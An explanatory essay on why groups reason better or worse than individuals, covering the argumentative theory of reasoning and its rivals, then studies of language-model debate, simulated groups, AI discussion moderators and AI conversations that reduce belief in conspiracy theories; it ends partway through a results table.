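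Groups can also do better when their members know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a case. When each member held clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who knew one another were the most successful. When everyone had the same evidence, groups of strangers did best. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew one another tended to pool their information.

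PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* lists other conditions from a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues. People mention more of the facts that only they know if somebody asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting. This can't be enough alone, because the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment all wrote down what they remembered before their discussion, and most of the groups whose facts were split among members still failed. Disagreement is also recommended in the list, but it did not help those students either.

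### What decides when nobody can prove the answer

Choosing the best student president is a matter of judgment, and groups mostly chose whoever had the most supporters at the start. In 25 of the groups that Stasser and Titus studied, three of the four members began with the same favourite, and 24 of these groups chose that candidate. In another 16 groups, two members agreed and the other two each preferred someone else. Of these groups, 13 chose the pair's candidate.

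A majority has less influence on a group's decision when members don't care much about the outcome. Kerr and colleagues describe groups that behave as if every option with at least one supporter had an equal chance of being chosen, so one person could prevail over ten about half the time. They suggest that this happens when members are barely committed to their opinions or care most about staying on good terms. In a 1992 study by Kerr, larger factions had less of an advantage on less important issues.

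Some positions are also easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens. Each juror first chose an amount to award, and the jury then agreed on a figure. The juries' figures were systematically higher than the median of their members' first choices. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people arguing for a higher award have an advantage over people arguing for a lower one. Nobody can say whether the higher awards were worse, because there is no correct amount to compare them with. A court could prevent the shift by taking the median of the jurors' separate figures, but the jurors would then learn nothing from one another.

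Status and persistence can also sway a group. In the experiments by Claidière and colleagues, four in ten people who were wrong accepted an answer that the researchers gave without reasons. On a question of taste, they would have had no way to check it. Becker and colleagues found that the most talkative member of a group influenced its estimate while knowing hardly more than the others. Someone who keeps repeating her position may gain influence because the others hear it more often and because, if Brauer and colleagues are right, she becomes more convinced of it herself.

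### Can the theory explain failure without explaining everything?

Mercier and Landemore claim that the argumentative theory explains why discussion sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They define deliberation as using reasoning to find and evaluate arguments for and against a proposition, and they say it requires at least two opinions, so that people who disagree can examine and answer each other's arguments. If only one opinion is present, or nobody speaks up for the other, nobody counters the myside bias and people become more extreme or more confident.

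The argumentative theory's prediction about polarization can be tested, because researchers can find out before a discussion whether the members agree. The prediction would have failed if opposed camps within a group had moved further apart, but in the experiments with 455 undergraduates they moved closer together. Persuasive arguments theory predicted the same result in the 1970s without any claim about evolution, so the result is no reason to prefer the argumentative theory.

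Hidden profiles fit the theory less well. The theory explains why people leave out facts that count against their preference, and why this does harm when no one prefers the best option. But it also suggests that disagreement should help, and it did not help the students who were divided between two rival candidates. Mercier and Landemore could reply that those students argued about the wrong candidates. By their definition, an opinion is part of a deliberation only if someone argues for it and others consider the arguments. This reply is fair, but it means that disagreement helps only if someone already leans towards the right answer or discovers it during the discussion.

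Errors under majority rule give the theory little support, because majority rule would produce them even if nobody gave reasons. One study that Kerr and colleagues reviewed is evidence against the theory. In it, lawyers' spurious arguments influenced groups more than they influenced individuals. If listeners are good at rejecting bad arguments, discussion should have weakened the effect of those arguments. A single study can't settle the matter, but the theory would be refuted if results like this turned up regularly.

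Researchers also disagree about how often groups outperform their best member. Mercier and Landemore cite a study of more than 200 project teams whose members had worked together for long periods. In that study, 97 percent of the teams did better than their best member would have done alone. But Kerr and colleagues report that reviews of the research generally find that groups do worse than their best members. Mercier and Landemore reply that some of the poor results come from tasks such as brainstorming, where people are supposed to produce ideas without criticising them.

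That is a sensible reason to set brainstorming aside, but the theory's defenders could misuse replies like it. Mercier and Landemore say that listeners who use an argument only to think of counterarguments are not really deliberating, so a defender could explain away any bad discussion by saying that the members failed to listen. Mercier and Landemore also point out that the theory covers only reasoning, and that politeness and other social habits affect discussions too. This is surely true, but defenders could also use it to excuse any failure.

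The theory can be refuted only if researchers decide which groups meet its conditions before they see the results. If those groups did no better than groups whose members all agreed, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Researchers could test the theory with a hidden profile by giving one member in half the groups enough facts to prefer the best option, while keeping each group's total information the same. The theory predicts that these groups would do much better, because that member would have a motive to bring out the missing facts and argue against the other options. There is a hint of this in the results from the students choosing a president. All seven groups that found the best candidate when the facts were split among members had at least two members who preferred him from the start.

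## Do these results show that reasoning evolved for argument?

The experiments support the claim that groups of people today often reason better than individuals when their members disagree, want the right answer and can show one another why it is right. Mercier and Sperber also claim that humans evolved reasoning mainly because it helped them argue. This second claim could be false even if the first is true, because an ability can be useful for something it didn't evolve to do. For example, people can train their sense of smell to judge wine, although smell didn't evolve for that purpose.

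### From fit to function

Mercier and Sperber connect the two claims by looking for "signature effects", the strengths and weaknesses one would expect if reasoning had a particular function. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), they first argue that reasoning is biased and lazy when people produce reasons, but more demanding when they judge other people's. They then argue that these features suit arguing and justifying oneself better than any other use.

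The weaknesses of reasoning matter here as much as its strengths, because a trait can work badly outside its normal setting. For example, someone who had only seen fish out of water might think their fins were useless.

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that their argument would be weaker if these features were by-products of something else. Some psychologists think the myside bias comes from the way the mind processes any information. If the bias did appear throughout cognition, it would no longer support the theory.

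How well a trait suits its present use can also mislead us about why it first evolved. Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, give the example of feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. Someone who studied only modern birds might correctly explain why they still have feathers but be wrong about why feathers first appeared. Reasoning could likewise have evolved for one use and lasted because of another.

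In a commentary published with the 2011 paper, the psychologists John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky objected that the group experiments show that argument helps reasoning, whereas the theory needs evidence that reasoning helps argument. To show that feet evolved for walking, they wrote, one must show that a different foot would make walking easier or harder, not just that walking strengthens the foot.

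This is a fair objection to relying on group results alone, but the experiments with printed arguments partly answer it. In Paris, many people changed their minds after reading an argument for the right answer, and nobody did after reading one for the wrong answer, so people who reason well about such puzzles should also be more persuasive.

### What the rival theories predict

Other theories explain the same findings differently. Defenders of these theories made some of the predictions below, and the others are what the theories seem to imply.

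| What reasoning is for | Myside bias | Success of groups | Across cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading others and judging their arguments | Strong when people make arguments, weak when they judge them | Depends on disagreement and an exchange of reasons | The same pattern everywhere, even without schooling |
| Improving one's own beliefs | A defect that should shrink with skill and effort | A side effect of having more people to find answers and catch errors | Effective solitary reasoning everywhere |
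| Finding the truth together | A way to divide the work among people with different views | The reason the ability evolved | The same pattern everywhere, even without schooling |
| Coordinating plans or managing reputations | Favours one's own side, even when judging arguments | Depends on who is speaking and who is watching | Found everywhere, but shaped by local alliances |
| Whatever a culture teaches people to use it for | Varies with training and custom | Depends on whether members have learned the same rules | Large differences between societies |

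### Reasoning for oneself

The traditional view, which Mercier and Sperber call intellectualism, is that reasoning evolved to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions. The psychologist Jonathan Evans defended a version of it in his commentary. Mercier and Sperber had dismissed the idea that reasoning evolved to deal with new situations, saying that this describes learning in general. Evans replied that learning only repeats what worked before, while reasoning lets people work out the consequences of something that has never happened. For example, politicians have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the catastrophe. Evans accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks it then took on the second function of foreseeing consequences.

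Mercier and Sperber answer that people may foresee the future mostly through imagination, and that it is unclear what reasoning adds. Much of the disagreement also comes from their narrow use of the word "reasoning", since they agree that most other kinds of inference serve the individual.

Some evidence suggests that people working alone do care about logic. Wim De Neys pointed out that even people who give the tempting wrong answer take longer on problems where intuition and logic conflict than on problems where the two agree. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball noted that people spend the most time on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about roses. If people only wanted support for what they believed, they could accept such arguments at once.

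These findings fit intellectualism, but they don't rule out the argumentative theory. People may notice the conflict by intuition, without considering any reasons. Stupple and Ball also mention a rival explanation for the extra time, that people allow themselves longer to find support for a conclusion they like.

Intellectualism has more trouble explaining the myside bias. Wald and Smith argue that if people merely lacked ability, their errors should be more or less random, but the myside bias always favours what they already believe. Vision, by comparison, directs attention to unexpected things, which helps people correct mistakes about what they see. Wald and Smith also cite Dan Kahan's evidence that American conservatives with better reasoning skills and more information about climate change are more likely to deny that humans are causing it. Greater skill therefore doesn't always reduce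 the bias.

An intellectualist can explain part of the bias as sensible searching. If you think your keys are in your trousers, you should look there first, because that is the quickest way to check. The philosopher Keith Frankish also suggested that people need to stick to their plans, and that finding reasons for a decision may help them do so. Mercier and Sperber reply that natural selection would have strengthened people's resolve directly. This reply isn't very convincing, because evolution often puts existing abilities to new uses. But Frankish's suggestion explains why people defend decisions, not why solitary reasoning would make their beliefs more accurate.

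Another possibility is that people reason for themselves by holding a conversation in their heads. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran took this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. It could explain why discussion suits reasoning so well, although they concede that it explains the myside bias less well than the argumentative theory does. Mercier and Sperber ask why a tool for solitary thought would have the structure of a dialogue. Computer programs that reason usually work without two sides arguing, so the structure looks like a trace of an earlier social use. This is a good reply if the dialogue structure evolved, but people may instead learn to think in dialogue by talking to others.

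### Finding the truth together

Wald and Smith agree with intellectualists that reasoning evolved to improve each person's beliefs and decisions, but they think it evolved to do so in groups. They compare reasoning in groups to wolves hunting in packs. Each wolf joins the hunt to feed itself and its young, and catches larger prey than it could alone. A wolf strong enough to kill the same prey alone would not have to share, but such strength may be unattainable or have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

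On this view, people have the myside bias because it divides the work of finding arguments among those who disagree. Groups also catch mistakes before someone builds a long chain of reasoning on them. Wald and Smith concede that the argumentative theory also explains the bias and the success of groups, so they look to the lives of early humans for evidence that could decide between the theories.

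Early humans probably lived in groups of at most a few hundred people, where everyone knew everyone else and a liar would soon have had nobody willing to work with him. Wald and Smith therefore think that people seldom needed arguments to overcome distrust. Lying might still have benefited the liar when the stakes were enormous, but that was rare. It might also have gone unpunished when the stakes were tiny, as when a friend never pays for coffee, but then it mattered little. But reasoning together would have been useful almost every day, because groups constantly had to decide where to look for food and when to move on.

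This argument works best against a theory about persuading strangers, but people also doubt friends they consider perfectly honest. In the earlier example, Andy knows Barbara well and doubts her only because he believes Steve has no girlfriend. Two hunters who trust each other completely may still disagree about where a herd has gone, and each will need reasons to persuade the other. Such disagreements would have arisen in the same group decisions Wald and Smith describe, so we can't learn which function came first by counting those decisions.

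The theories differ more clearly when a speaker's interests conflict with the truth. Persuading others for one's own benefit is central to the argumentative theory, but it is a secondary use of reasoning if reasoning evolved to help people find the truth together. Wald and Smith are open to a mixed view in which both functions helped reasoning to spread, and the experiments provide no evidence against it.

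### Plans, alliances and reputation

Other theories also give reasoning a social function, but tie it less closely to accuracy. The philosopher Andy Norman (2016) proposed that reasoning evolved to align people's intentions. He objected that if reasoning served only speakers, listeners would soon learn to ignore it. Wald and Smith think this misreads the argumentative theory, because in the main case both sides gain. If Jim has found more food than he can gather alone, he can use a good argument to persuade Sally to help him in return for a share.

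David Pietraszewski suggested that people argue partly to settle conflicts of interest and partly to show whose side they are on. If so, who is speaking should affect how good an argument seems. Mercier and Sperber predict that people who put the same effort into understanding an argument will judge it equally strong whoever makes it, though the source may affect how much effort they put in and whether they agree in public. They cite an experiment by Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019), in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

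Mercier and Sperber treat this result as preliminary. It also needs to be reconciled with the experiments by Claidière and colleagues, in which an argument from the researchers seemed to persuade more people than one from an ordinary participant. People may have judged the arguments equally good but had an extra reason to accept the researchers' answer. Testing this would require measuring both how strong people think an argument is and whether they change their minds.

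People use reasons to show loyalty, but Mercier and Sperber point out that people can also show it by stating an opinion or wearing a badge, so the need to show loyalty doesn't explain why humans evolved an ability to find and judge reasons.

Jean-Louis Dessalles proposed that people argue to show off how well they detect lies and errors. His example was the commentaries, whose contributors he thought would have been much less keen to point out flaws if the journal had left out their names. Mercier and Sperber reply that people usually give the first passable argument that comes to mind, whereas someone trying to impress should look for the best one. They compare reasoning to a crow's drab but useful tail rather than a peacock's showy one.

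The reply explains why people don't polish their own arguments. It explains less well why they are eager to find faults in other people's, and finding faults could impress an audience without much polish. Anonymous discussion is a better test because nobody can gain a reputation from it. In the climate experiment by Xie and colleagues, groups improved a good deal in an anonymous chat. This counts somewhat against Dessalles, though people may bring habits from ordinary life, where their names are known.

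### Learning to reason from others

Cecilia Heyes and Catarina Dutilh Novaes suggest that deductive reasoning, in which a conclusion must be true if the premises are, is a practice people learn from their culture. Biological evolution would then explain only the more general abilities that let people learn it. A culture might have kept the practice because it was useful in argument, so this view could be compatible with Mercier and Sperber's account of what reasoning is for, but not with their account of how humans came to have it.

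Training seems to improve how people argue. Deanna Kuhn reported that young adolescents who argued with one another online for several months later wrote better individual essays than a matched comparison group. Maralee Harrell argued that people without training are generally poor at understanding, judging and making arguments. Mercier and Sperber reply that many of the studies behind such claims test whether people can analyse arguments. They compare this to analysing grammar, since someone can speak fluently without knowing what a verb is. This doesn't fully answer Kuhn, whose students became better at considering both sides. But an ability can improve with practice and still have an evolved basis, as running does.

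Mathematics shows how culture and evolution could both contribute to reasoning. Mercier and Sperber accept that nobody could rediscover modern mathematics alone, but they argue that a student who really understands a proof must already be able to see that each step follows. She learns which steps to take and in what order. People also make many simple deductions spontaneously, such as concluding that the dog is dead when they hear that John killed it.

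Cross-cultural evidence could show how much depends on teaching, but most of it comes from a narrow range of societies. Darcia Narvaez noted in her commentary that most participants in psychology studies come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which hold less than 12 percent of the world's population. The Japanese results widen the range, but Japan is also rich and has universal schooling.

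Children in traditional societies are therefore an important test. According to Mercier and Sperber, adults in many of these societies seldom talk with children and don't feel they have to justify their orders. Yet in a study by Castelain and colleagues (2016), young Maya children seemed able to tell some strong arguments from weak ones.

Mercier and Sperber admit that such experiments have a weakness, which also affects the earlier one about the missing dog. A child who believes the character who saw the dog may be responding only to the new information, without understanding it as a reason for a conclusion. Even if the Maya children did understand the arguments, they could have learned to do so from other children.

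### Why don't people check their own arguments?

We might expect people who can spot weak arguments to apply that skill to their own arguments. The people who rejected their own arguments in the swap experiments presumably had the skill when they wrote them a few minutes earlier. Using it then would have given them more accurate beliefs and better arguments.

Mercier and Sperber's answer, that waiting for a critic to raise objections takes less effort, makes sense when two people can argue back and forth at length, but less so when a mistake would have serious consequences or the speaker has only one chance. Christopher Wolfe reported that essays persuade readers better when they raise and rebut objections. Leaving objections out therefore weakens the writer's case, which is odd if reasoning evolved to persuade. But readers can't answer back, so an essay is very different from the kind of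 conversation in which reasoning supposedly evolved.

Wolfe also found that people wrote one-sided essays just as often when they argued for a position they disagreed with. This suggests that the bias can come from the task of making a case as well as from belief. The finding fits a theory about persuasion fairly well, though Wolfe presented it as evidence against Mercier and Sperber. His participants read material from both sides before writing, so they were less biased in looking for evidence than in using it.

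Wald and Smith face the same difficulty. They say that better solitary reasoning was presumably impractical or would have required unacceptable sacrifices. But people already have the skill, so Wald and Smith have to explain why applying it to one's own reasoning would have had such serious drawbacks. Both theories depend on an assumption about these drawbacks that the experiments do not test.

### Would groups do better on any theory?

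Groups could outperform individuals even if reasoning had evolved entirely for solitary use, as long as their members overlook different things and can recognise a mistake once somebody points it out. As Wald and Smith note, engineers catch errors by running the same calculation on separate computers, which were not built to argue.

In their commentary, Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson gave a similar explanation for the selection task. Group members hear more possible answers, with reasons for them, and they all want to find the right one. Neither condition requires an ability that evolved for argument.

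This objection is largely right. By the Bayesian measure of an argument's strength, group success supports the argumentative theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under its rivals. Groups would be likely to succeed under nearly all of these theories, so their success does little to decide between them.

The experiments with swapped answers are more useful because each participant judged her own argument alone. Differences between people's errors therefore can't explain why she defended the argument as her own but rejected it when she thought it was someone else's. This is better evidence against intellectualism than the success of groups, however many succeed. But it doesn't favour the argumentative theory over Wald and Smith's, since both predict that people depend on others to find their mistakes.

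### What evidence could decide

Intellectualism would gain support if people reliably checked their own arguments when a mistake would have serious consequences and nobody else could correct it. It would also gain support if the myside bias affected perception and memory as much as reasoning, because the bias would then not be specific to reasoning, so it would not be evidence of what reasoning is for.

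Researchers could test the argumentative theory against Wald and Smith's by forming groups of five in which four members prefer the same option and everyone earns the same reward if the group chooses well. If the bias serves to divide the work, some of the four should start looking for arguments for the neglected option, but if it serves to persuade, they should keep looking for arguments for the option they prefer. Wald and Smith could reply that the bias is a fixed habit that doesn't adjust to each group. The two theories might then predict the same behaviour in nearly every experiment, and only better knowledge of early human life could show which is right.

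Theories about alliances and reputation make clearer predictions. If they are right, people should rate the same argument as weaker when it comes from an opponent, even if they study it just as carefully, and groups should gain less from discussion when it is anonymous.

The best test of cultural learning would be to repeat the swap experiment in societies with little formal schooling, using everyday problems instead of written syllogisms. If people there were as careless about other people's arguments as about their own, the asymmetry would probably come from schooling or custom. If they showed the same asymmetry as the American participants, schooling could not be its cause, but people might still have learned it from everyday conversation.

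## What happens when language models argue in groups?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also exchange arguments. In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, read one another's answers and reasons before settling on a final answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure that many later studies built on. Each copy first answers the question alone. A program then shows each copy what the others wrote and asks for an updated answer. After a few rounds, the program takes the answer that most copies give.

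Copies of the same model can disagree because language models choose their words partly at random. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counted 595 gems, while another made a mistake in its algebra and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 a round later.

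On arithmetic problems, a single copy of ChatGPT was right 67 percent of the time, a majority vote among three copies 69 percent, and a debate among three copies 82 percent. On school maths problems, the figures were 77, 81 and 85 percent. Sometimes the debate reached the right answer even though every copy started out wrong. But each debating copy wrote at least two answers, while each voting copy wrote only one. The gap between 81 and 85 percent is also small enough to be due to chance.

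### Debate against a simple vote

To find out whether the exchange itself helps, researchers have to compare debate with a vote that uses at least as much computation. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), voting scored higher even though it used less computation than debate. The paper tested two small models on seven sets of questions, with five copies of the model in each group. The first model averaged 72 percent alone, 74 percent in the best of nine kinds of debate, and 77 percent when the five copies voted on their first answers. The second averaged 62, 70 and 72 percent, respectively.

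Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Suppose each copy has an urn with six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers by drawing one at random, so it is right 60 percent of the time. In each round, it sees five answers, including its own, and for each one adds a matching marble to its urn. If the other copies are also right 60 percent of the time, an average of three of the five new marbles will be for the right answer. Nine of the urn's fifteen marbles are then for the right answer, which is still 60 percent.

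Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present one. A single debate may move the copies towards the truth or away from it, but on average debate leaves them no more accurate than before. Voting does help, because a majority of five independent copies would be right 68 percent of the time.

In the urn model, each copy counts the other answers and ignores the reasons for them. If good arguments persuaded the copies more often than bad ones, the share of right marbles would tend to rise. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, so good arguments seem to have had little advantage.

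Other studies have more closely matched the amount of computation each method uses. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of questions. Each method beat a single copy of the model told to think step by step in at most 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Debate did even worse against voting when both used a similar amount of text.

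*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that voting matched or beat debate in 93 percent of 980 comparisons with equal budgets, while debate was significantly better in 0.5 percent. In a debate, each copy of the model uses part of its budget to read the others' answers, which leaves less for its own reasoning. Voting had the largest advantage when budgets were tight. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three-round debates among three small models were no better than a vote on nine separate answers. Nearly all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange.

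Most of these tests used small or older models, so the results may not hold for the strongest models now available.

### When debate adds something

Debate between language models can fail because models with the right answer abandon it. In one set-up in *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model judged whether answers were correct. In 35 to 40 percent of the cases where they initially disagreed, arguments from wrong copies led a correct one to change its verdict. These copies lacked the resistance to bad arguments that the argumentative theory attributes to people.

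Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy of the model from changing an answer once it was right. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 71 percent in ordinary debate and 77 percent for voting. Some of this gain is luck, since a copy that guesses gets several chances to hit on the right answer and can't lose it. When copies instead kept any answer that matched the majority, which requires no answer key, debate reached 75 percent, slightly less than voting.

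Debate should also help more when the models make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training, so they often share an error that none of them can point out. Zhang and colleagues therefore mixed two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. With the procedure from 2023, the mixed group averaged 77 percent, compared with 74 and 70 percent for the groups that used only one model. It gained mainly on questions that only one of the models could solve.

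Mixed debates improve on ordinary debate, but perhaps not on voting. On the seven sets of questions where voting is possible, the mixed debates averaged 80.0 percent, while a vote among answers from GPT-4o mini alone averaged 80.4 percent.

Results from other mixed groups are also uneven. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed groups overturned 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 percent for single-model groups. But *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups only occasionally beat the best single-model group, and in *SLMJury* a mixed group did worse than its strongest member alone. Different models don't necessarily make different mistakes, and a weaker model may persuade a stronger one. Mixing models is most promising when each has knowledge the others lack and the group can identify which one is right.

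### Replaying human discussions

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. Shao tested this practice by replaying 100 of the DeliData conversations about the selection task. He created one agent, a copy of a language model playing a role, for each human participant. Each agent received the cards its participant had chosen before the discussion, but not the right answer. In the main version, Shao also instructed the agents to defend their participants' choices. The agents needed these starting choices because current models solve the puzzle far more often than people do, so they would otherwise have improved on the human answers without any discussion.

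Shao used one DeepSeek model in a chat setting and a reasoning setting. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had posted a message, 51 percent ended in full agreement. The agents replaying those groups agreed 85 percent of the time in the chat setting and 96 percent in the reasoning setting.

The agents might have recognised a famous puzzle, so Shao disguised it by replacing the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle". In the reasoning setting, 99 percent of groups still agreed, but 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The table covers all 100 groups. Its human figures are low partly because they include silent participants, whose earlier answers still counted.

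| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Share of agreements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% | 46% |
| Chat setting, original cards | 54% | 32% | 63% |
| Reasoning setting, original cards | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Chat setting, disguised cards | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| Reasoning setting, disguised cards | 25% | 74% | 25% |

The agents agreed about as often when Shao made every discussion run to its full length, which ruled out the simple explanation that the program ended discussions as soon as they agreed. Unlike some of the people, the agents almost never stayed silent. Many also abandoned their roles. In the reasoning setting, only 17 percent kept their assigned answer throughout, so some of the apparent persuasion may have been the model solving the puzzle on its own.

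The study is a preprint about one puzzle, and most of its results come from one model. Groups using a second model, Qwen3-14B, agreed 66 percent of the time, also more often than people did. Shao chose the comparison of 45 groups after seeing the results, but comparing only the answers people had submitted gave nearly the same gap. The program required a final answer from every agent, while people could leave without updating theirs. The disguised rule is less natural than the original, and no human groups tried it, so we don't know how often people would agree on a wrong answer to it.

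Even so, the results are a strong reason to be cautious about using simulated groups as evidence about people. A researcher who relied on these agents would expect far too much agreement, and running more simulations wouldn't help because the error is mostly in one direction. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't work either. When Shao replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less than the students had. The sample was only 20 students, but it suggests that the error depends on the subject.

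Simulated groups may still reproduce some features of human discussion. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used a procedure like that of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, who had people discuss estimates in a text chat. Groups of three models from different companies improved through discussion, and the models kept the improvement when they later answered separately, as people had. A simulation could therefore correctly predict whether discussion helps on average but not how much disagreement remains afterwards.

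### Does agreement among models signal truth?

In the reasoning setting, Shao's agents agreed almost every time on both versions of the puzzle, but the answers they agreed on were right 88 percent of the time on the original and 25 percent on the disguised one. An observer could not have told from the agreement alone which accuracy to expect.

As with people, agreement among models is better evidence that an answer is right when they reach it separately. Shao also ran the original puzzle with each agent unable to see the others' messages. In the chat setting, only 31 percent of these groups agreed, but 85 percent of the agreements were right. When the agents could see the messages, 87 percent of groups agreed, but only 63 percent of the agreements were right. In the reasoning setting, 91 percent of groups agreed without seeing messages, and all of those agreements were right. With messages,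 every group agreed, but 12 percent were wrong.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found a similar pattern with three other models. Debate raised the accuracy of two of them by about one percentage point and did not clearly improve the third. But after debating, all three copies in a group gave the same wrong answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than copies that had only reconsidered their own answers, so their three votes were worth less than three independent ones.

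Anyone using agreement between models as a check should therefore collect each model's answer before showing it the others' answers, and preferably use models with different training. Even then, agreement isn't proof, because separate models can make the same mistake.

### Language models as moderators

A language model can also help a human group without giving it an answer. Two experiments have tested this on hidden profiles, which are tasks where members must combine facts that only one of them knows. Both compare groups that had a model as moderator with groups that had no moderator, so they don't directly measure how much each group improved.

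In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. Every member's own facts favoured the same second-best city. In some groups, the language model GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of the pros and cons. It had no information about the cities beyond what people wrote.

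The moderator got people to share more. Groups with the moderator mentioned about three more facts out of a possible 30, and every member contributed something new in 61 percent of them, compared with 39 percent of groups without a moderator. But only 23 percent of these groups chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of groups without a moderator and 30 percent of those with a human one. These differences could be due to chance.

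Many groups shared enough facts to identify the best city but still chose the one they had first preferred. If all the groups had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent of those with the AI moderator and 60 percent of those without one would have chosen the best city.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had better results with 138 groups of three, who chose among candidates for a university post. After each message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a neglected candidate. It sent a message only if it rated one of these above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others it wrote to each member privately. All three members chose the best candidate in 33 percent of groups without a moderator and in 57 percent of groups with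 either kind of moderator.

Several differences could explain why only this moderator helped. It used a newer model, chose when to intervene and argued against early agreement. The participants also knew they could identify the best candidate by counting "exceptional" ratings. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one member of each group probably favoured the right one from the start. In the experiment with the cities, nobody had a reason to favour the right answer at the start. The argumentative theory predicts that such an advocate should make a large difference, but confirming this would require an experiment that varied only whether the group had one.

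Part of the gain may also have come from the moderator helping some groups agree on the right answer rather than find it. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and moderated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Moderated groups with private messages shared hardly any more of the important facts than groups without a moderator.

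The effect of a model's arguments is harder to isolate when the model joins the discussion with its own answer. In an experiment in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), people were at first right 54 percent of the time on the questions they went on to discuss with a language model, while the model was right 75 percent of the time. People could therefore have improved by about 21 percentage points by adopting the model's answers without considering its reasons.

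## When an AI argues with a person, does the person weigh the reasons?

Someone who changes her mind after talking to a language model may have weighed its reasons, or she may have assumed it was right. Suppose Dana believes NASA faked the moon landings, because the flag seems to flutter in the photographs and there is no wind on the moon. She reads in a model's reply that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out, and she becomes less sure.

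If Dana is weighing reasons, we should see five things. She should change her mind less if the model leaves out the rod and all other evidence. She should respond about the same whether she thinks she is talking to a machine or a person. The model should have less success talking her out of true beliefs than false ones. She should still have doubts about the hoax weeks later, because the rod still explains the flag. And the arguments should affect her other beliefs where they apply. If she accepts that thousands of people could hardly have kept such a secret for 50 years, she should also doubt other theories that require huge numbers of people to stay silent.

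### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans online to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers analyzed only those who gave at least 50.

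Participants then talked with the model for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. For a randomly chosen treatment group, the model argued against the theory, using what each person had written about it. A control group talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs are better. The control group was necessary because people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between.

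In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Afterwards, 27 percent of the treatment group gave a rating below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. On average, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their confidence in it.

These participants were arguing about something they believed, which matters because earlier evidence that people judge arguments fairly came mostly from puzzles they had no stake in. Those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world changed less, but their belief still fell by about 6 points more than in the control group. Most participants remained believers, however. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton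 compares conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and argues that the longings behind them remain.

*Science*, which published the study, later issued a warning about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still put the fall at about 20 percent. The exact figures from 2024 may change a little. Independent evidence is more reassuring than the researchers' own reanalysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science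 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments.

### Taking the evidence away

The 2024 conversations mixed facts with friendliness, fluent writing and a lot of text, and any of these might have changed people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand therefore repeated the experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), changing one feature at a time. Their first study had 1,290 participants and their second had 903.

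| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI must not use evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| AI must inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
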